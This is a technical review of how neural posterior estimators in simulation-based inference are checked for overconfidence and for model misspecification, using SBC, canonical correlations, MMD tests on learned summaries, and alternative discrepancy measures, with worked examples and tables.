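Hermans and colleagues used highest-density coverage to test the main methods available in 2021 on seven problems, ranging from a queueing model to gravitational waves. Their training sets contained between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. They measured coverage on at least 5,000 new pairs for amortized methods and on 300 for the others. Every method, including ABC, was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worst for non-amortized methods with few simulations, though using many simulations did not guarantee good coverage. Because the simulator was assumed to be correct, all of the overconfidence came from approximation error.

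Ensembles of five networks had higher coverage than their average member, but some remained overconfident. Hermans and colleagues called for methods that err on the side of wide posteriors. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, describes several that followed. One is balancing, which adds a penalty to the training loss. For NPE, let d(θ,x) = q(θ|x)/(q(θ|x)+p(θ)). The penalty grows as the network departs from the condition

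$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta,x)}[d(\theta,x)]+\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)p(x)}[d(\theta,x)]=1 .$$

The left-hand average is over matched pairs, in which θ produced x, and the other is over mismatched pairs, with θ and x from separate simulations. The model posterior satisfies the condition exactly. A posterior that is much too narrow often misses the true parameter, which lowers the average over matched pairs, while the average over mismatched pairs stays close to zero. The sum then falls below 1, and the penalty pushes the network towards wider posteriors. Delaunoy found that balanced networks were often conservative or close to calibrated.

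Delaunoy used Bayesian neural networks for simulators too slow to run many times. These networks average over many plausible weight settings instead of choosing one, and they reduced overconfidence even with small training sets. Both remedies address uncertainty from imperfect training, but neither gives the network information about how the simulator differs from reality.

A network that learns nothing from the data can also score well on a conservative objective. If q always equals the prior, d is ½ everywhere and the balance condition holds exactly. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* that penalties on coverage error have the same weakness.

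### Networks that ignore the data

A network that always returns the prior also passes SBC on θ. The true value θ̃ and the L draws all come independently from the prior, so the rank is uniform. Highest-density coverage is also correct, and so is TARP coverage if the reference points do not depend on the data. Many researchers thought this was an inherent limit of SBC.

Modrák and colleagues showed that the limit comes from ranking θ alone. In the normal example, if the network returns the prior, θ̃ is usually above most of the draws when the sample mean m is high and below most of them when m is low. These errors cancel in the overall histogram. Ranking a quantity f(θ, x) that also depends on the data, such as |θ − m|, avoids this. The true mean θ̃ is typically within 0.1 of m, while draws from the prior, which has a standard deviation of 5, are typically several units away. Usually at most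 two of 99 draws are closer to m than θ̃ is, so the ranks pile up near zero and a few simulations are enough to reveal the error.

Modrák and colleagues recommend the joint likelihood of the data as a default test quantity, alongside the parameters themselves. They tried it on a model with two unknown means:

| Fault in the posterior | Result with the joint likelihood |
|---|---|
| Ignores all 3 observations | large discrepancy after a handful of simulations |
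| Ignores 1 of 3 observations | reliable detection after about 20 simulations |
| Ignores 1 of 20 observations | only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations |

In the last case, the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the problem fairly quickly. They also proved that for any wrong posterior, some data-dependent quantity will fail the test. Their proof uses the ratio of the model posterior to q, which is unavailable in practice because computing it requires knowing the model posterior. Testing many quantities to find a suitable one increases the risk of false alarms.

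Most users of NPE cannot compute a likelihood either, so they need substitutes such as |θ − m|. Another substitute is TARP with data-dependent reference points, which ranks the distance between θ and a point chosen using x. Lemos and colleagues used data sets of 50 observations to test a network that returned the prior. The network passed with random reference points but failed when they placed each point near the first observation.

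A network is more likely to ignore part of the data than all of it. Let s be the output of the summary network. The average error of the whole estimator splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid x)\,\|\,q\big)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid x)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid s)\big)}_{\text{information lost in the summary}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid s)\,\|\,q\big)}_{\text{inference network's error}} .$$

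Rank tests on θ can detect only the inference network's error. The distribution p(θ|s) is the correct posterior given only the summary s, so it is calibrated however much information the summary network discards. A data-dependent test quantity can detect that loss only if it uses a feature of the raw data that the summary may have lost.

Olischläger and colleagues explain how training can get stuck in this state. If some summaries carry no information about a parameter, the inference network learns to ignore them. The summary network then receives almost no signal that would make them more informative. Their diagnostic looks for parameters, or combinations of parameters, that the summaries fail to capture. It computes the singular values of

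$$\mathrm{Cov}(s)^{-1/2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,\theta)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta)^{-1/2}$$

over a set of simulations. These values are the canonical correlations between summaries and parameters. The smallest, ρ_min, measures how well a linear combination of summaries can recover the worst-preserved combination of parameters. If ρ_min is low, the summary network is the likely culprit. If it is high and the posteriors are still poor, suspicion falls on the inference network.

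Whether a value of ρ_min counts as high depends on how much the data can reveal about the parameters. With true parameters as the target, ρ_min cannot exceed √(1−v), where v is the ratio of average posterior variance to prior variance for the least certain combination of parameters. One test problem has 64 unknown means with prior variance 1 and ten observations of each with variance 1. There v is 1/11, so a perfect summary scores only 0.95. Using posterior means from a trusted reference method as the target removes this limit. A low value can still be a false alarm if the summaries encode the parameters non-linearly. A high value shows that the posterior mean is recoverable, but not that the posterior's width or shape is.

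On simulated images of gravitational lenses with 17 parameters, ρ_min was 0.61 with one type of inference network and 0.73 with another. Olischläger and colleagues then added a loss that trains the summaries to predict the posterior mean. This raised ρ_min to at least 0.87 and made the posteriors for the two least certain parameters much narrower. In a model of eye movements, adding the loss improved the estimates but left calibration error about the same, so a calibration test alone would hardly have revealed that anything was missing. The extra loss did not help where ρ_min was already high, as it was for three of the four summary networks in a study of social contact among mice.

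### Why the real data never enter

Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, write the property behind these calibration checks as an average over the simulator's own output. For a credible region R(x), the coverage on simulated data is

$$C_{\text{sim}}=\iint \mathbf{1}\{\theta\in R(x)\}\;p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\;dx\,d\theta .$$

The coverage that matters to the user is

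$$C_{\text{real}}=\iint \mathbf{1}\{\theta\in R(x)\}\;p^*(x\mid\theta)\,p^*(\theta)\;dx\,d\theta ,$$

where p* describes the real parameters and the data they produce. The real distribution p* does not occur in C_sim. Nor does it affect SBC with any test quantity, TARP, the training of the L-C2ST classifier or the balance condition. Bürkner, Scholz and Radev (2022), in *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?*, accordingly class SBC among the checks that need a model and an approximator but no observed data.

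Suppose two laboratories use the same simulator, prior and trained network, but the measurements have variance 1, as simulated, in the first laboratory and variance 5 in the second. Every calibration check on simulated data gives both laboratories the same result. If the network matches the model posterior perfectly, its 95% intervals contain the real mean 95% of the time in the first laboratory and 62% of the time in the second. Running more simulations would only make the estimate of C_sim more precise.

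C_sim would limit C_real if the user could bound the ratio

$$w(\theta,x)=\frac{p^*(x\mid\theta)\,p^*(\theta)}{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)} .$$

If w never exceeded 2, a miss rate of 5% on simulated data could rise to at most 10% on real data. But simulations can't establish this bound, and neither can unlimited real measurements unless their true parameters are known. For example, when the prior is wide, an instrument that reads 0.5 too high barely changes the distribution of x but makes w enormous for the pairs of parameters and measurements that actually occur.

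SBC can also use pairs from other sources, including simulations conditional on the observed data and labelled real data. With labelled data from the laboratory where the variance is 5, the ranks under the exact model posterior would form a U-shaped histogram.

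## Testing real data with maximum mean discrepancy on learned summaries

A user can compare real data with the simulator's output without knowing any true parameters. If the two differ, the network is probably extrapolating, and its posterior may be wrong. Schmitt and colleagues built a test for this difference that uses the maximum mean discrepancy between real and simulated summaries.

### How MMD works

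MMD compares two distributions by means of a kernel κ(a, b), a function that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖a−b‖²/2ℓ²), which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width ℓ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. For distributions P and Q,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(a,b),$$

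where a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ from Q. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only then.

With N real points and M simulated ones, sample averages replace the expectations:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(a_i,a_j)+\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(b_i,b_j)-\frac{2}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(a_i,b_j).$$

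The first two sums include the similarity of each point to itself, which is always 1, so the estimate is too high on average. When P = Q, its expected value is (1−κ̄)(1/N+1/M), where κ̄ is the average similarity of two independent draws. Leaving out these terms removes the bias but requires at least two points in each sample. Schmitt and colleagues accept the bias because many users have only one real data set.

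The result depends heavily on the kernel width. For N(0,1) against N(1,1), the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{2\ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2+2}}\left[1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2(\ell^2+2)}\right)\right],$$

which is about 0.03 at ℓ = 0.1, 0.18 at ℓ = 1 and 0.01 at ℓ = 10. With a very narrow kernel hardly any two points are similar, and with a very wide one they all are, so in both cases the three averages are close together.

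The power of a test, its chance of detecting a real difference, depends on how large the MMD is relative to its random variation when the distributions are equal. This variation also changes with the width ℓ, so the width with the largest MMD does not necessarily give the most powerful test. The table gives the MMD and its variation for two samples of 20 points, with self-pairs left out. "Noise" is the standard deviation of the estimate when both samples come from N(0,1).

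| Width ℓ | Noise | MMD², mean shifted by 1 | Ratio to noise | MMD², SD doubled | Ratio to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.177 | 4.6 | 0.094 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 0.010 | 7.0 | 0.0006 | 0.4 |

The widest kernel gives the smallest MMD for the shifted mean but the best chance of detecting the shift. The same kernel is nearly useless for detecting the doubled standard deviation, because a very wide kernel responds almost entirely to the difference in means. Schmitt and colleagues sum Gaussian kernels of several widths, so their MMD values are not on the same scale as those in the table. They got essentially the same results with a heavier-tailed kernel.

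### The test on learned summaries

MMD could compare raw data sets, but the short vectors from the summary network are easier to compare. Schmitt and colleagues also prefer summaries to checks based on the estimated posterior, since a distorted posterior can look legitimate.

They add a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(\theta\mid h(x))\big]+\gamma\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big[\,h(x),\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\,\big].$$

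Here h is the summary network and γ is a weight that the user sets. The new term pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard Gaussian. In theory the network can reshape its summaries this way without losing information, though the extra term may make training harder. Schmitt and colleagues found no loss of posterior quality when the simulator was correct.

After training, the test takes five steps:

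1. Simulate M new data sets, say 1,000, and compute their summaries.
2. Compute the summaries of the N real data sets.
3. Calculate the MMD between the two sets of summaries.
4. Simulate N further data sets, calculate the MMD between their summaries and the reference set, and repeat this many times. The results form the null distribution, which is the distribution of the MMD when there is no simulation gap.
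5. Take the 95th percentile of the null distribution as the critical value. If the real MMD is larger, reject the simulator, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

N is the number of real data sets, not the number of observations in each. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Posterior Inference*, a tutorial for the first version of BayesFlow, points out that the null distribution must use the same N. With M = 1,000, the bias of the estimate is about 90 times larger for one real data set than for 100.

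The test's false-alarm rate stays at 5% with or without the Gaussian term. If the real data come from the prior predictive distribution, their summaries have the same distribution as the simulated ones, whatever the network computes. A difference in the distribution of summaries therefore implies a difference in the distribution of the data, but the summaries may not capture every difference in the data. The Gaussian term makes the test more sensitive by putting the summaries on a common scale that suits the kernel.

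With a single real data set, the test reduces to something simpler. The first term of the estimate is 1, and the second involves only simulations. What remains is the average similarity between the real summary z and the simulated ones. If the S simulated summaries are exactly standard Gaussian, this average is

$$\left(\frac{\ell^2}{\ell^2+1}\right)^{S/2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z\|^2}{2(\ell^2+1)}\right),$$

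which depends only on the distance of z from the origin. The test then rejects exactly when that distance is unusually large. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) uses the distance directly, after adjusting for the covariance of the summaries, with a rejection level such as 5%.

A real data set whose summaries lie near the origin therefore always passes, even if it is atypical. With 192 summaries, nearly all simulated data sets lie between 12 and 16 units from the origin. A real data set at the origin would be unlike any of them, yet it would have the lowest possible MMD.

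### How many summaries to use

Schmitt and colleagues give an example of misspecification that does not show in the summaries. The simulator draws two values from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 2, but the real values have variances 1 and 3. The average has variance 1 in both cases, so if it is the only summary, no test on summaries can detect the difference. This does not harm calibration, because a posterior based on the average has the right width.

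In their first experiment, Schmitt and colleagues estimated the two means of a two-dimensional normal distribution from 100 observations with variance 1. They altered the prior, changed the variance of the observations, or replaced some observations with noise from a different distribution. With two summaries, the test detected the wrong priors but missed the wrong variance and the noise. With four summaries, it detected all of them. The wrong variance and the noise hardly affected the posterior means of the two-summary network but caused larger errors in the four-summary network. A sequential method gave similar results.

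Under this simulator, the two sample means contain all the information in the data about θ, so two summaries are enough for estimation. If the real variance is 5 instead of 1, the variance of a sample mean across data sets rises only from 1.01 to 1.05, so the summaries look ordinary and the inference network stays within its training range. Four summaries can also capture other features, such as the spread of the observations. These features make the wrong variance detectable, but they also make the inference network extrapolate, as the SD did in the benchmark by Cannon and colleagues.

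Schmitt and colleagues measured error against the model posterior, so their results leave out model error. As in the normal example, the exact intervals are overconfident at variance 5. The two-summary network would reproduce them almost perfectly, and the test would not detect a problem. The four-summary network has larger errors, but it is more useful for someone deciding whether to trust the intervals, because the test does detect the problem. A user could also train two networks, one with few summaries for estimation and one with more for the test.

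Kühmichel and colleagues' rule of thumb gives four to eight summaries for this task. Adding more improves detection of a flaw only if the extra summaries respond to it. Suppose a flaw moves one summary by 4 standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged. With one real data set and a 5% false-alarm rate, the distance test detects this flaw 96% of the time with two summaries but only 20% with 192, because random variation in the extra 190 hides the shift.

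Misspecification is easier to detect when the parameters describe the feature that is wrong. Schmitt and colleagues also used 40 summaries to estimate the 20 parameters in the means and full covariance matrix of a five-dimensional normal distribution. A network for this task has to encode the spread of the data, and the test detected wrong priors, heavy tails and added noise.

The method also works with summaries chosen by hand. In a model of cancer cells and the surrounding tissue, Schmitt and colleagues used two cell counts and two distances between cells. A small network transformed these summaries to a Gaussian shape. The real tissue contained dead regions that the simulator did not model. When 75% of the susceptible regions were affected, the test's power was essentially 1.

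### Does a larger MMD mean a worse posterior?

Schmitt and colleagues suggest that the MMD on the learned summaries can serve as a proxy for the error in the posterior, which a user normally cannot measure. They tested this on a model of reaction times in which evidence for one of two answers accumulates randomly until it reaches a threshold. The model has five parameters, and the network used ten summaries. Because MCMC can sample this model's posterior, they could measure the network's approximation error as the MMD between 4,000 draws from MCMC and 4,000 from the network. They then replaced 10% of the reaction times in 100 data sets with very fast guesses, very slow responses, or a mixture of the two.

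| Contamination | Error against MCMC, median [95% interval] | Summary MMD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 [0.13, 0.56] | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 [0.23, 1.01] | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 [0.83, 3.18] | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 [1.44, 3.40] | 2.68 |

The two columns rise together, but each summary MMD covers a group of 100 data sets, and errors varied widely within each group. In the group with slow responses, some posteriors were as accurate as those from clean data, although the group as a whole was clearly abnormal. The comparison with MCMC also leaves out model error. One of the parameters is the shortest possible reaction time, so a single guess faster than its true value makes even the exact posterior's estimate too low.

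Another experiment shows that the proxy can fail. The simulator was a neural network that generates images of handwritten digits, and the task was to infer 20 style parameters. Schmitt and colleagues trained an estimator with 64 summaries on the digits 0 to 4 in a limited range of styles. In a second version, the inference network also received the digit's label. The table gives the summary MMD and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the estimated styles for some of their test sets.

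| Test images | MMD, no label | RMSE, no label | MMD, with label | RMSE, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4, familiar styles | 0.020 | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.124 |
| Digits 0–4, extreme styles | 1.592 | 0.418 | 0.165 | 0.896 |
| Digit 6 | 3.485 | 0.973 | 2.248 | 1.223 |
| Digit 7 | 3.786 | 0.993 | 2.033 | 1.021 |
| Digit 9 | 5.702 | 0.745 | 2.470 | 0.693 |

Every unfamiliar set had a higher MMD and a larger error than the familiar one. Among the unfamiliar sets, however, a higher MMD did not always come with a larger error. Without labels, digit 9 had the highest MMD of the five new digits but the smallest error. For the extreme styles, adding the label cut the MMD by a factor of about ten, while the error more than doubled. A user can therefore treat a high MMD as a reason to distrust the intervals, but can't use its size to decide how much to widen them.

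### The COVID-19 model and the German data

The most realistic experiment used a model of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany and 192 learned summaries. Schmitt and colleagues simulated 1,000 series from this model and 1,000 from each of three variants that lacked one component. They repeatedly drew one, two or five series from each variant and tested them against the full model at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

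| Component missing from the test data | Power, 1 series | Power, 2 series | Power, 5 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government interventions | .998 | .958 | about 1 |
| Observation process | .789 | .804 | about 1 |
| "Carrier" compartment | .631 | .690 | about 1 |

The single-series power figures are inconsistent with the MMD values that Schmitt and colleagues report. All three variants have the same critical value. For the variant without carriers, 97.5% of the MMDs were above 3.74, so a power of .631 requires a critical value above 3.74. For the variant without interventions, 2.5% of the MMDs were below 3.72, so a power of .998 requires a critical value below 3.72. The five-series figures do not have this inconsistency.

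Schmitt and colleagues then tested the cases that Germany reported between 1 March and 21 April 2020. The MMD was in the bulk of the null distribution, well below the critical value. They concluded that the model was well specified for this period, which is a stronger claim than the result justifies.

Germany supplied only one series. Even if the reported powers are correct, a test on one series would miss the absence of carriers 37% of the time. A pass is 95% likely if the full model is right, so a pass favours the full model over the variant without carriers by only about 2.6 to 1. The ratio is 4.5 to 1 against the variant without an observation process and 475 to 1 against the one without interventions.

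These odds are for variants in which the world is simpler than the simulator. Users usually worry about the opposite, that reality contains something the simulator lacks, and the experiment did not measure the test's power to detect that.

The pass does support the claim that the network had trained on series with similar summaries. This makes a large extrapolation error less likely, so if the network also did well on simulated data, its output is probably a reasonable approximation to the model posterior. The pass is not evidence that the model posterior is calibrated. In the normal example, correlated observations or an instrument that reads 0.2 too high make the exact interval overconfident but leave the mean and SD looking ordinary, so a test on these two summaries would nearly always pass.

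### How current software runs the test

sbi, a Python toolkit for simulation-based inference, offers the test as a single function. The user supplies real and simulated data and gets back a p-value, the fraction of null MMDs that are at least as large as the real one. To build the null distribution, the function shuffles the simulations 1,000 times. Each time it treats the first N as if they were real and compares them with the rest, using at most 1,000 simulations in all. sbi's *How to detect model misspecification* describes this as a test on the network's internal summaries, but by default the function compares raw data. To test the summaries, the user has to set the mode to "embedding" and supply the trained network.

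The function uses one Gaussian kernel, whose width is the median distance between the real and simulated points. It recalculates this width for the real data and for every shuffle, so an outlying data set gets a wider kernel. With a single standard Gaussian summary, a real value 3 standard deviations from the centre gives an MMD² of 0.69. The MMD² is 0.78 at 10 standard deviations and levels off at 0.79. The p-value is still meaningful, but the MMD is a poor measure of how severe the misspecification is.

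A worked example in the toolkit's documentation shows how much the result depends on the choice of summaries. The simulator is a model of the voltage in a nerve cell, and the parameters are the strengths of its sodium and potassium currents. The prior allowed values up to 40 and 5, but the test trace came from a cell with values of 70 and 15. The network still returned a posterior, although the true values were outside the prior's range. sbi reports these p-values:

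| Data compared | Trace from outside the prior | Trace from inside the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Raw voltage trace | below .001 | .764 |
| Seven hand-made summaries | .151 | .536 |
| Seven hand-made summaries, two traces | .012 | not tested |
| 20 learned summaries | .014 | .416 |

Until a second trace was added, the test on hand-made summaries failed to detect a difference that was obvious in a plot of the traces. The documentation advises caution about the result for learned summaries because the network was trained without the Gaussian term. As explained above, omitting that term affects the test's sensitivity, not its false-alarm rate. False alarms could still arise because the example uses the network's 500 training simulations as the reference set, and an overfitted network may summarise those differently from new data. Using new simulations as the reference set avoids this problem.

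BayesFlow 2 includes the Gaussian term as an option. Kühmichel and colleagues note that users can apply any outlier score to the summaries. The next section compares the alternatives.

### False alarms and misses

A 5% false-alarm rate is manageable for one data set, but testing a million data sets separately would produce about 50,000 false alarms even if the simulator were perfect.

Testing many data sets together can cause a different kind of false alarm. Suppose the prior for the mean in the normal example has a standard deviation of 5, but the real means vary with a standard deviation of only 1. Each data set looks ordinary by itself, but the summaries of the whole group are far less spread out than the simulated ones, so with enough data sets the test will reject. This simulation gap hardly affects calibration, because the exact 95% intervals still cover the real means about 95% of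 the time. A user who gets a rejection should therefore check whether the prior or the simulator is responsible.

An alarm from the test can also be useful when the simulator is correct. Schmitt and colleagues point out that it flags data sets the simulator can produce but rarely does, and the network has had little training on such data.

Evidence from applications is still limited. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) describes a real data set with a low MMD where the network's posterior almost perfectly matched MCMC. For some other data sets, the network's posterior was too far from the correct one for reweighting its draws to fix it. The one match is encouraging, but a single case cannot show how often a low MMD accompanies a bad posterior.

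A test on summaries misses some flaws because the summaries leave out the relevant feature. Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, avoid this by training a second model to predict the distribution of individual observations given the summary, then calculating the MMD between this prediction and the actual observations. Their method adjusts the summary only if the test detects a problem. In the normal example with real variance 5, a test on the sample mean alone would almost never detect the flaw. At kernel width 1, the MMD² between the 100 observations and the predicted distribution would be about 30 times its noise level.

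This version of the test has difficulty with a small number of outliers. If a fraction ε of the observations comes from some other distribution R, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(P,\,(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon R\big)=\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R).$$

With 5% contamination, ε² is 0.0025, and the kernel limits how large MMD²(P,R) can be. In the normal example with 100 observations and kernel width 1, five outliers add at most 0.004 to MMD², however extreme they are. That is about one standard deviation of the noise, so the test would often miss them, although they could move the sample mean by any amount. Khoo and colleagues chose MMD because this limit keeps outliers from dominating the adjusted summary, but their test also produces false negatives when contamination is mild.

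## Choosing among discrepancy measures

MMD is one of several ways to compare real data with simulations. The user can set the alarm threshold for any of them from simulations, so they can all have the same false-alarm rate. The choice affects which flaws the test can detect, how many real data sets it needs and how long it takes. Below, z is the vector that the test compares, either a raw data set or its summaries.

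### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far one real vector lies from the average simulated one, relative to the spread of the simulations:

$$D^2(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the simulated vectors. For a single summary, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the simulated vectors are Gaussian, D² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per summary, so the 5% threshold for two summaries is 5.99. The distance works with one real data set and takes almost no computation, although Σ has an inverse only if there are more simulations than summaries. With N real data sets, N times the squared distance of their average gives a sensitive test for a shift in the mean, but that test does not detect a change in spread.

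D² can be misleading when the simulations do not form a single cluster. Suppose half of all simulated outbreaks die out after infecting 2% of the population and the other half infect 80%. A real outbreak that infects 41% lies at the simulated average, so its D² is zero, even though the simulator never produces anything like it.

### Energy distance and sliced Wasserstein distance

The energy distance compares two whole distributions P and Q. It takes the average distance between points from different distributions and subtracts the average distances within each:

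$$E(P,Q)=2\,\mathbb{E}\|a-b\|-\mathbb{E}\|a-a'\|-\mathbb{E}\|b-b'\| .$$

The energy distance is an MMD with a kernel based on distance, as Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) note in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*. It has no kernel width to choose, and it detects both changes in the earlier MMD table reasonably well. For two samples of 20 points, shifting the mean by one standard deviation gives an energy distance 6.0 times its noise level, and doubling the standard deviation gives 2.0 times. MMD did slightly better on each change with the best kernel width for that change, but no single width was best for both. The number of distances to compute grows with the square of the sample size. Comparing 1,000 real data sets with 1,000 simulated ones takes about two million distances, which is still quick.

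The Wasserstein distance measures how far one sample has to move to become the other. In one dimension, it is enough to sort both samples and pair them in order. In many dimensions, the computation is slow and the estimate converges slowly as the samples grow. The sliced version avoids both problems by projecting the data onto L random directions u and averaging the one-dimensional results:

$$\mathrm{SW}_2^2=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{u}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(u^{\top}a)_{(i)}-(u^{\top}b)_{(i)}\Big]^2 ,$$

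where (i) marks the i-th smallest value. Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, turned this into a test that gets its threshold by shuffling the labels "real" and "simulated". For N points in total, d dimensions and B shuffles, the running time is proportional to LN(d + log N + B). They proved that the smallest difference the test reliably detects shrinks like 1/√n if L grows with n, where n is the size of the smaller sample, and that no test can improve on this rate.

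In their experiments in 60 dimensions, the test was competitive with MMD when two coordinates had too large a spread, but weaker when the mean shifted. Random directions dilute a flaw that affects only one summary. A shift of δ in one of d summaries raises the squared distance by only δ²/d on average. Bischoff and colleagues saw the same effect with 10,000 samples and a shift of one standard deviation in a single dimension. As the number of dimensions rose to 1,000, only a classifier consistently distinguished the samples. Their MMD used a fixed kernel width, which put it at a disadvantage.

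Neither measure offers much for a single real data set. The energy distance then depends only on the average distance from z to the simulations, and the sliced Wasserstein distance reduces to

$$\mathrm{SW}_2^2=\frac{\|z-\mu\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{d},$$

which ranks data sets by their ordinary distance from the simulated average. The Mahalanobis distance is better here because it also accounts for the spread of each summary. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) had only one real observation for its MMD and warns that a comparison with a single point cannot reflect the full process that generated it.

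### The classifier two-sample test

A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) trains a classifier to tell real data from simulations. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of real and simulated examples and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
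4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare the number of correct answers with a binomial distribution with success probability ½, which describes guessing.

The classifier learns which features differ, so the user does not have to choose a kernel or a scale. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared two categories of conference papers using about 216 test examples. Their neural classifier detected the difference every time, while a standard MMD test detected it 91% of the time.

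If accuracy in the test set is ½ + ε, the approximate power at level α is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n_{\text{test}}}-\tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}}\right).$$

For a mean shift of one standard deviation, the best possible classifier has 69% accuracy, so a power of 80% requires about 40 test examples. With half the data held out for testing, the classifier test needs 40 real and 40 simulated examples in total, while a t-test needs only 17 of each. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) proves that, for Gaussian data with known covariance, a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy loses at most a constant factor compared with the best test of means, but notes that this factor can matter in small samples. Accuracy ignores how confident each prediction was. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) uses the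 predicted probabilities instead, and proves that for Gaussian mean shifts this matches the power of the optimal test in large samples.

C2ST does not work with one real data set. Even a perfect classifier needs five test examples to reach significance at the 5% level, because the chance of guessing four in a row correctly is 6%, and five in a row 3%. If the data set contains 100 measurements, treating each one as an example does not solve the problem. In the normal example, the 100 real values share one θ and have a standard deviation of about 1, while single values from different simulations have a standard deviation of about 5.1, so a classifier would distinguish them even if the simulator were perfect.

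A low accuracy may also mean that the classifier is poor. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians, and the best possible accuracy at telling the two distributions apart was 65%. With too few samples or too small a network, their classifier scored about 50%, the accuracy expected when the distributions are the same.

### Log density and neural evidence estimation

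The probability density that the simulator assigns to the real data is p(x_o), the prior predictive density at x_o, also called the marginal likelihood or evidence. A low value means that the simulator rarely produces such data. Its size means little by itself, so the test compares it with the densities of M simulated data sets:

$$p\text{-value}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{p(x_i)<p(x_o)\}.$$

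A test based on either density or Mahalanobis distance works with one real data set. For Gaussian summaries, density falls as the Mahalanobis distance rises, so the two tests reject the same data sets. When the simulations form several clusters or a curved cloud, density is the better measure. In the outbreak example, a final size of 41% has a density near zero, so the density test rejects it.

The p-value depends on how the user expresses the data. Multiplying a summary by a constant changes every density by the same factor, which doesn't affect the p-value, but a non-linear transformation can change it. If the user replaced a summary with its percentile among the simulations, the density would be the same everywhere between 0 and 1, so even the most extreme simulated value would look ordinary.

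For most simulators, the density has to be estimated. MMD and the energy distance avoid this step, and *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (2025) lists this as one of MMD's advantages over power divergences. In September 2026, Chatha, Bu and Zelner proposed estimating the density with neural evidence estimation (NEE) in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*. NEE trains a normalizing flow on the simulated data sets alone. A normalizing flow is a network that turns data into Gaussian noise by reversible steps, and once trained it gives a density for any data set. Chatha and colleagues check the flow with a C2ST between simulations and its samples, both of which are plentiful. The p-value test was already in the sbi toolkit but had no accompanying publication.

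In their main experiment, the data were the share of a population of 100 that had shown symptoms by each of ten time steps. They generated 1,000 "real" outbreaks from the susceptible–infected–recovered (SIR) model and tested five models, each with a flow trained on 2,000 simulations. The table gives the share of outbreaks for which the test rejected each model, after a correction for running five tests.

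| Model tested | Level 10% | Level 5% | Level 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR (correct) | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Constant risk of infection | 42.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| No recovery | 42.4% | 41.9% | 41.4% |
| Immunity can be lost | 8.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Incubation period added | 39.4% | 35.1% | 32.4% |

The test failed to reject each wrong model in more than half of the outbreaks. For the models with constant risk and no recovery, the rejection rate hardly depends on the significance level. This suggests that about four in ten outbreaks were clearly incompatible with these models, and the rest looked ordinary under them. Chatha and colleagues suspect that many data sets were ambiguous, for example because no outbreak took off. The noise they added to help the flow train may also have blurred small differences, since its standard deviation was at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model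 in which immunity can be lost includes the correct model as a limiting case, so a low rejection rate is appropriate for that model.

A second experiment used the final number of infections in five age groups. When susceptibility varied by age, the test rejected a model without age differences in 49.5% of 1,000 trials.

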